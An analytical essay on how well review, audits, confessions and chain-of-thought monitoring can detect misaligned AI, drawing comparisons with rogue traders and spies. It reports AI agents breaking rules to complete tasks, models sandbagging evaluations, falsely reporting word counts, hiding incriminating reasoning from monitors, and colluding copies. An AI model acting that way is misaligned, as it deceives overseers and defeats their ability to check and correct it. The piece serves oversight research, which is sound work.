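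Even on the least charitable reading, most of these agents broke rules to complete the tasks people had given them. That makes them more like Leeson or Kerviel, who wanted their results to look good, than like Montes, who did her job well while quietly serving another aim. None of the nine cases involves a model that did what Montes did. The agents also needed things from other people's systems, such as answers, login details or somewhere to leave messages, which gave the victims and the security tools something to notice.

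## What reviewing AI output can and cannot reveal

Perhaps no AI system yet resembles Montes, but the human cases are a reason to take seriously the possibility that reviewers have no good way of noticing one that does.

An AI system capable enough to be useful can do good work whatever its aims are. If it misbehaves only rarely, or in ways that leave no trace in the finished work, its output will look much like that of a well-behaved system. A reviewer can therefore infer from good output that the system is capable, but can learn little about its aims.

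This argument doesn't show that any particular system is misaligned, or that misalignment is common. It also fails when the misconduct appears in the work being reviewed, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

### The child who hires a chief executive

Cotra (2021) made this argument in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, which compares training an AI model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult. The child has inherited a $1 trillion company and must use interviews and work trials, without CVs or references, to choose someone to run it. Some applicants are "Saints", who want to help, some are "Sycophants", who do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some are "Schemers", who want the company for their own purposes.

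The child could ask for a business plan, pick whoever makes the same decisions a child would, or give each applicant a trial period. A Schemer could pass all these tests by behaving like a Saint until the job was secure. The child stands for the people training the model, and hiring stands for training, which searches through possible models for one that performs well.

Leeson, Kerviel and most of the AI agents that broke rules in 2026 resemble Sycophants, while Montes resembles a Schemer.

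Cotra says the analogy is imperfect, and the human cases suggest one reason. The child is helpless because nobody will supply references or records, whereas Société Générale and the SEC could have checked with outsiders at any time but did not. AI developers are also in a better position than the child, because they can read what a model did at each step and repeat the task as often as they like.

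A second weakness is that Montes formed her loyalties outside the office, whereas training shapes a model's aims as well as its skills. Optimists, as Cotra describes them, expect training to find a model that does roughly what its developers intended, or one with no long-term goals. Pessimists think that pursuing long-term goals is a natural way to perform well on complex tasks, so training will tend to produce models that have such goals.

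The history of spies and traders can't settle that disagreement, because we can't estimate the share of misaligned models from the share of disloyal people in an intelligence agency. It does show how little performance reviews reveal about a disloyal person who works well.

### How many bad acts would a reviewer catch?

Suppose an AI system misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. Reviewers read the output of 5 per cent of tasks, chosen at random, and recognise half of the bad ones they read. The chance that they catch any given bad act is

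0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025,

or 1 in 40. A million tasks would include about 100 bad acts, so the chance of catching at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The reviewers would therefore very probably learn that something was wrong, but they would catch only two or three of the 100 acts. On average, the system would have completed 400,000 tasks before the first catch. That delay may be acceptable for small shortcuts but is much too long for break-ins.

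They would also have read 50,000 outputs. If they wrongly flagged 1 good output in 1,000, they would raise about 50 false alarms along with two or three real ones. Someone who has to clear 20 false alarms for each real one may well start clearing every alarm quickly, as the control staff did with Kerviel's trades.

If the bad acts produce output that looks just like good work, the recognition rate is zero, and reviewers will catch none of them whether they read 5 per cent of the output or all of it. More sampling helps only if reviewers can recognise misconduct when they see it.

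An organisation can try to measure its recognition rate by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper about the time that AI saves, cites evidence that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. The method also cannot test whether reviewers would recognise a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of, because nobody can plant an example of it.

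The same paper has a rule for deciding when to stop reviewing. If an error rate of q would be acceptable, reviewers should first see about 3/q clean results on that kind of task. The number comes from

(1 − q)^(3/q) ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05,

which means that a system with an error rate of q would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this takes 30,000 clean reviews. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors it takes 60,000, and if they recognise none, no number is enough.

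A clean record still counts for something. Suppose that before any review, an expert thinks a system has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned. She puts 10 per cent on misalignment that would show up as in the first example, and 10 per cent on misalignment that never shows in the output. Reviewers then read 50,000 outputs from a million tasks and find nothing. A system of the first misaligned type would have had only an 8 per cent chance of this, so its weight falls from 10 to 0.8. The other weights stay the same, and the chance of misalignment is now

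(0.8 + 10) ÷ (80 + 0.8 + 10) ≈ 12 per cent.

Review has ruled out most of the misconduct that review could detect, and the chance of misalignment has fallen from 20 to 12 per cent. Further clean reviews could never bring it below 10 ÷ 90, or about 11 per cent, so the expert would need another kind of evidence to lower it further.

### Trust and workload

The examples depend on reviewers reading carefully, but a good reputation can make them less careful. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers checked drafts, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. When reviewers had been told that the rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of the briefs in the first group and in none in the second.

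The reviewers seem to have been AI models working from written instructions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. They were able to find the errors, but misplaced trust stopped them from checking. Across the whole experiment, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected the figure, and the 16 that let an error through had never looked at such a line.

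Organisations can hide an AI system's reputation from the reviewer. The paper cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading descriptions restored AI code reviewers' ability to find faults, but warning them about the descriptions did not.

A large volume of output can also weaken review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI.

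The number of changes grew 3.1 times from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The table applies the published shares to a starting base of 100 changes, which grew to 310.

| Review of the change | Share before | Share after | Changes before | Changes after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
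| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People at the company were reviewing more code than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at grew about ninefold, and roughly half of all changes received human approval without any comment.

The usual measures of quality did not get worse. The company accepted about the same share of changes as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

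These figures are reassuring about ordinary mistakes, which tend to cause problems that somebody has to fix. They are much weaker evidence about deliberate misconduct, because engineers would have no reason to reverse a change that did its job and also did something nobody had asked for.

### Which exposure routes carry over to AI

Performance review seldom exposed trusted people, so the more useful comparison is with the routes that did.

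| Route | Human example | Nearest equivalent for an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash crisis | Madoff | Usually none, since a model has no debts |
| Source on the other side | Hanssen | The owner of a computer system that an agent has entered |
| Tip | John Walker | Complaints from users, or reports by other models |
| Outsider's investigation | Wirecard | Tests by outside evaluators |
| Accident | Crundwell | A breakdown that somebody traces to an agent |
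| Confession | Iguchi | A model's report on its own conduct |
| Routine check | Kerviel | Reading the logs or repeating the task |

An AI system lacks much of what gave people away. Investigators can't compare its bank deposits with its meetings, and it has no former wife who might report it to the FBI. A misaligned model may also have no handler, in which case there may be no file in a foreign capital to buy. Sources on the other side exposed many of the spies, so in this respect the human record makes detection look easier than it would be for AI.

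Unlike employers reviewing their staff, AI developers can replay a task from any point, examine the activity inside the model and test many copies of it at once. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs of a test, 3,000 runs have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of misbehaviour.

Anything a review finds in one copy of an AI model is also evidence about the other copies, whereas one dishonest trader at a bank suggests little about the next desk. But identical copies are unreliable reviewers of each other, because they share whatever aims they acquired in training. The optimists in Cotra's essay hope to reward models for reporting each other's misconduct, while the pessimists expect misaligned models to find it more worthwhile to cooperate with each other. Using a different model as the reviewer reduces the problem, though models trained in similar ways may have similar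 faults.

Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model behaved badly in ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole task records before restoring limited access.

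### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers can test how well an audit works by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues published a blind auditing game of this kind in 2025, and it inspired two later studies.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied sandbagging, in which models conceal what they can do. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to identify them. Unlike the other 2025 game, this one included harmless models, so false alarms counted as mistakes.

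The auditors first had 160 hours of working time to read transcripts, question the models and measure their internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly identifying all three harmless models as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

The first result shows that the auditors had no reliable method, but not that they were worse than guessing, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19 per cent of the time. Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. The models' makers were also trying to defeat the auditors, so a fault that arose by accident might be easier to find.

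Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it did not reliably tell the two apart. But a developer may not need to tell them apart to find out what a model can do, because it can give every model the training and then measure the result, much as a bank can send every trader on leave without suspecting any of them.

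In the second, larger study, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. The auditor was an AI agent built on a fairly small model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

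Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

The average covers large differences between behaviours. The agent, using conversation alone, identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. It reliably found flattery and self-promotion because the models displayed them in ordinary answers.

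Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and at other times it could not separate the evidence from the noise or did not work out what the evidence meant. Société Générale had the same trouble with its 74 alerts.

Real audits would be harder in one way, because the agent in this study always had something to find. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour, and if the model is harmless, all ten guesses would be wrong. But a stronger agent with more time would presumably find more. The study suggests that audits find some hidden behaviours, and that an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

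### Training models to confess

Human offenders rarely confess early, because confessing brings punishment and they may never be caught. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to change those incentives for a language model. After its main answer, the model writes a second text listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. Training rewards this confession only for honesty, and admitting to a shortcut does not reduce the reward for the main answer.

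Rewarding a model for an honest confession, instead of punishing it, removes the usual reason to hide misconduct. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself and still keep what it gained by cheating.

They argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the program that scores it. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the problem. The model might also fool the scorer of its confession half the time by lying, but it can instead show how it cheated, which is easy to verify. If this convinces the scorer more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

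In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted the words, but some of the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the main answers and the confessions. During training, the answers fooled the scorer more often, while the confessions became more accurate.

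OpenAI reports that across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to more than 95 per cent of its misconduct. If the model broke instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of its misconduct.

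OpenAI says that most of the missed cases came from genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous. It calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly about the rules it is asked about but never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* doubts that confessions will keep working as models improve. Verifying an admission is easy, but verifying a statement that nothing went wrong is as hard as checking the whole task. A model that was good at predicting which false statements would go undetected could learn to make them.

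This objection seems right about the method's limit, though it doesn't affect the results so far. The researchers scored confessions on misconduct that they had provoked and could recognise. The evidence is good for offences like Kerviel's, where the offender knows the rule and breaks it to get a better result. We can learn very little from it about a model that resembled Montes.

### Reading the reasoning

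Most hopes for going beyond output review rest on the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, argued that systems which reason in human language give reviewers a rare opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave. It also accepted that some misconduct would go unnoticed.

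OpenAI's first findings were encouraging. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reported that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make them much harder to monitor. In March 2026 the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which treated the models' lack of control over their reasoning text as a safeguard.

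GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, weakened that safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls its chain of thought (CoT) better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one comparison from the system card, a longer safety document, Astra controlled its reasoning text in 60.9 per cent of cases, against 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Three days after the release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

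OpenAI still treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection, though it calls the alignment of the model itself the primary one. It now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools outside the company. Its worst findings came mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and that the results show the need for audits that don't depend on the chain of thought.

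*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critique published on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI already relies on chain-of-thought monitoring even though it expects to lose that method. Part of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is well aligned comes from monitoring its reasoning, so weaker monitoring also weakens that evidence. The critique predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be inadequate for what OpenAI now uses it for.

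One of OpenAI's figures shows why this matters. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices:

flags = bad acts × share that the monitor notices.

If the monitor noticed the same share for both models, Astra misbehaved half as often. If it noticed 80 per cent of Sol's bad acts and 60 per cent of Astra's, Astra misbehaved

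0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67

times as often, a fall of only a third. The share noticed would have to halve to explain away the whole improvement, which seems a lot for monitors that also see a model's actions. Astra also did better in tests that judge what a model does, and the critique does not dismiss those for the same reason. So Astra probably is better behaved than Sol, though perhaps by less than the flags suggest.

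People at OpenAI who defend the monitoring stress that reading a model's reasoning alone is different from reading everything. Tomek Korbak, a researcher there, says the company's monitors in practice see both the reasoning and the actions, and still work reliably. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra than for Sol, where full context means both reasoning and actions. Both could be true if monitoring has become worse but is still good enough for most serious cases.

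The cause is also disputed. Korbak attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, and denies that changes to the model's design or training pressure on its reasoning text were responsible. According to the critique, the fall is too large for greater capability alone to explain. Training pressure is a reasonable concern because rewarding or punishing the reasoning text can make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI has reported accidentally grading chains of thought in some earlier training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside response to that report, welcomed its publication but called for practices that would reliably catch such mistakes before they affected several models.

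Astra makes limited use of a technique that lets a model do more of its processing before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Without one, a company that gave up some efficiency to keep its models' reasoning readable could lose ground to one that did not. Monitoring also uses compute, which OpenAI estimates at 20% for its new safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

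The loss of readable reasoning matters more for some kinds of misconduct than for others. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, its actions appear in the log whatever the model wrote beforehand. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models. But a model that deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) leaves only a poor answer, which might be an honest failure. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to do this covertly.

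Even here, reviewing results has some use if reviewers compare them with each other. The LessWrong critique points out that a model that did badly on one task but well on harder tasks of the same kind would have an odd record, which an evaluator could notice without reading its reasoning. A similar comparison could have raised doubts about Kerviel's declared profits.
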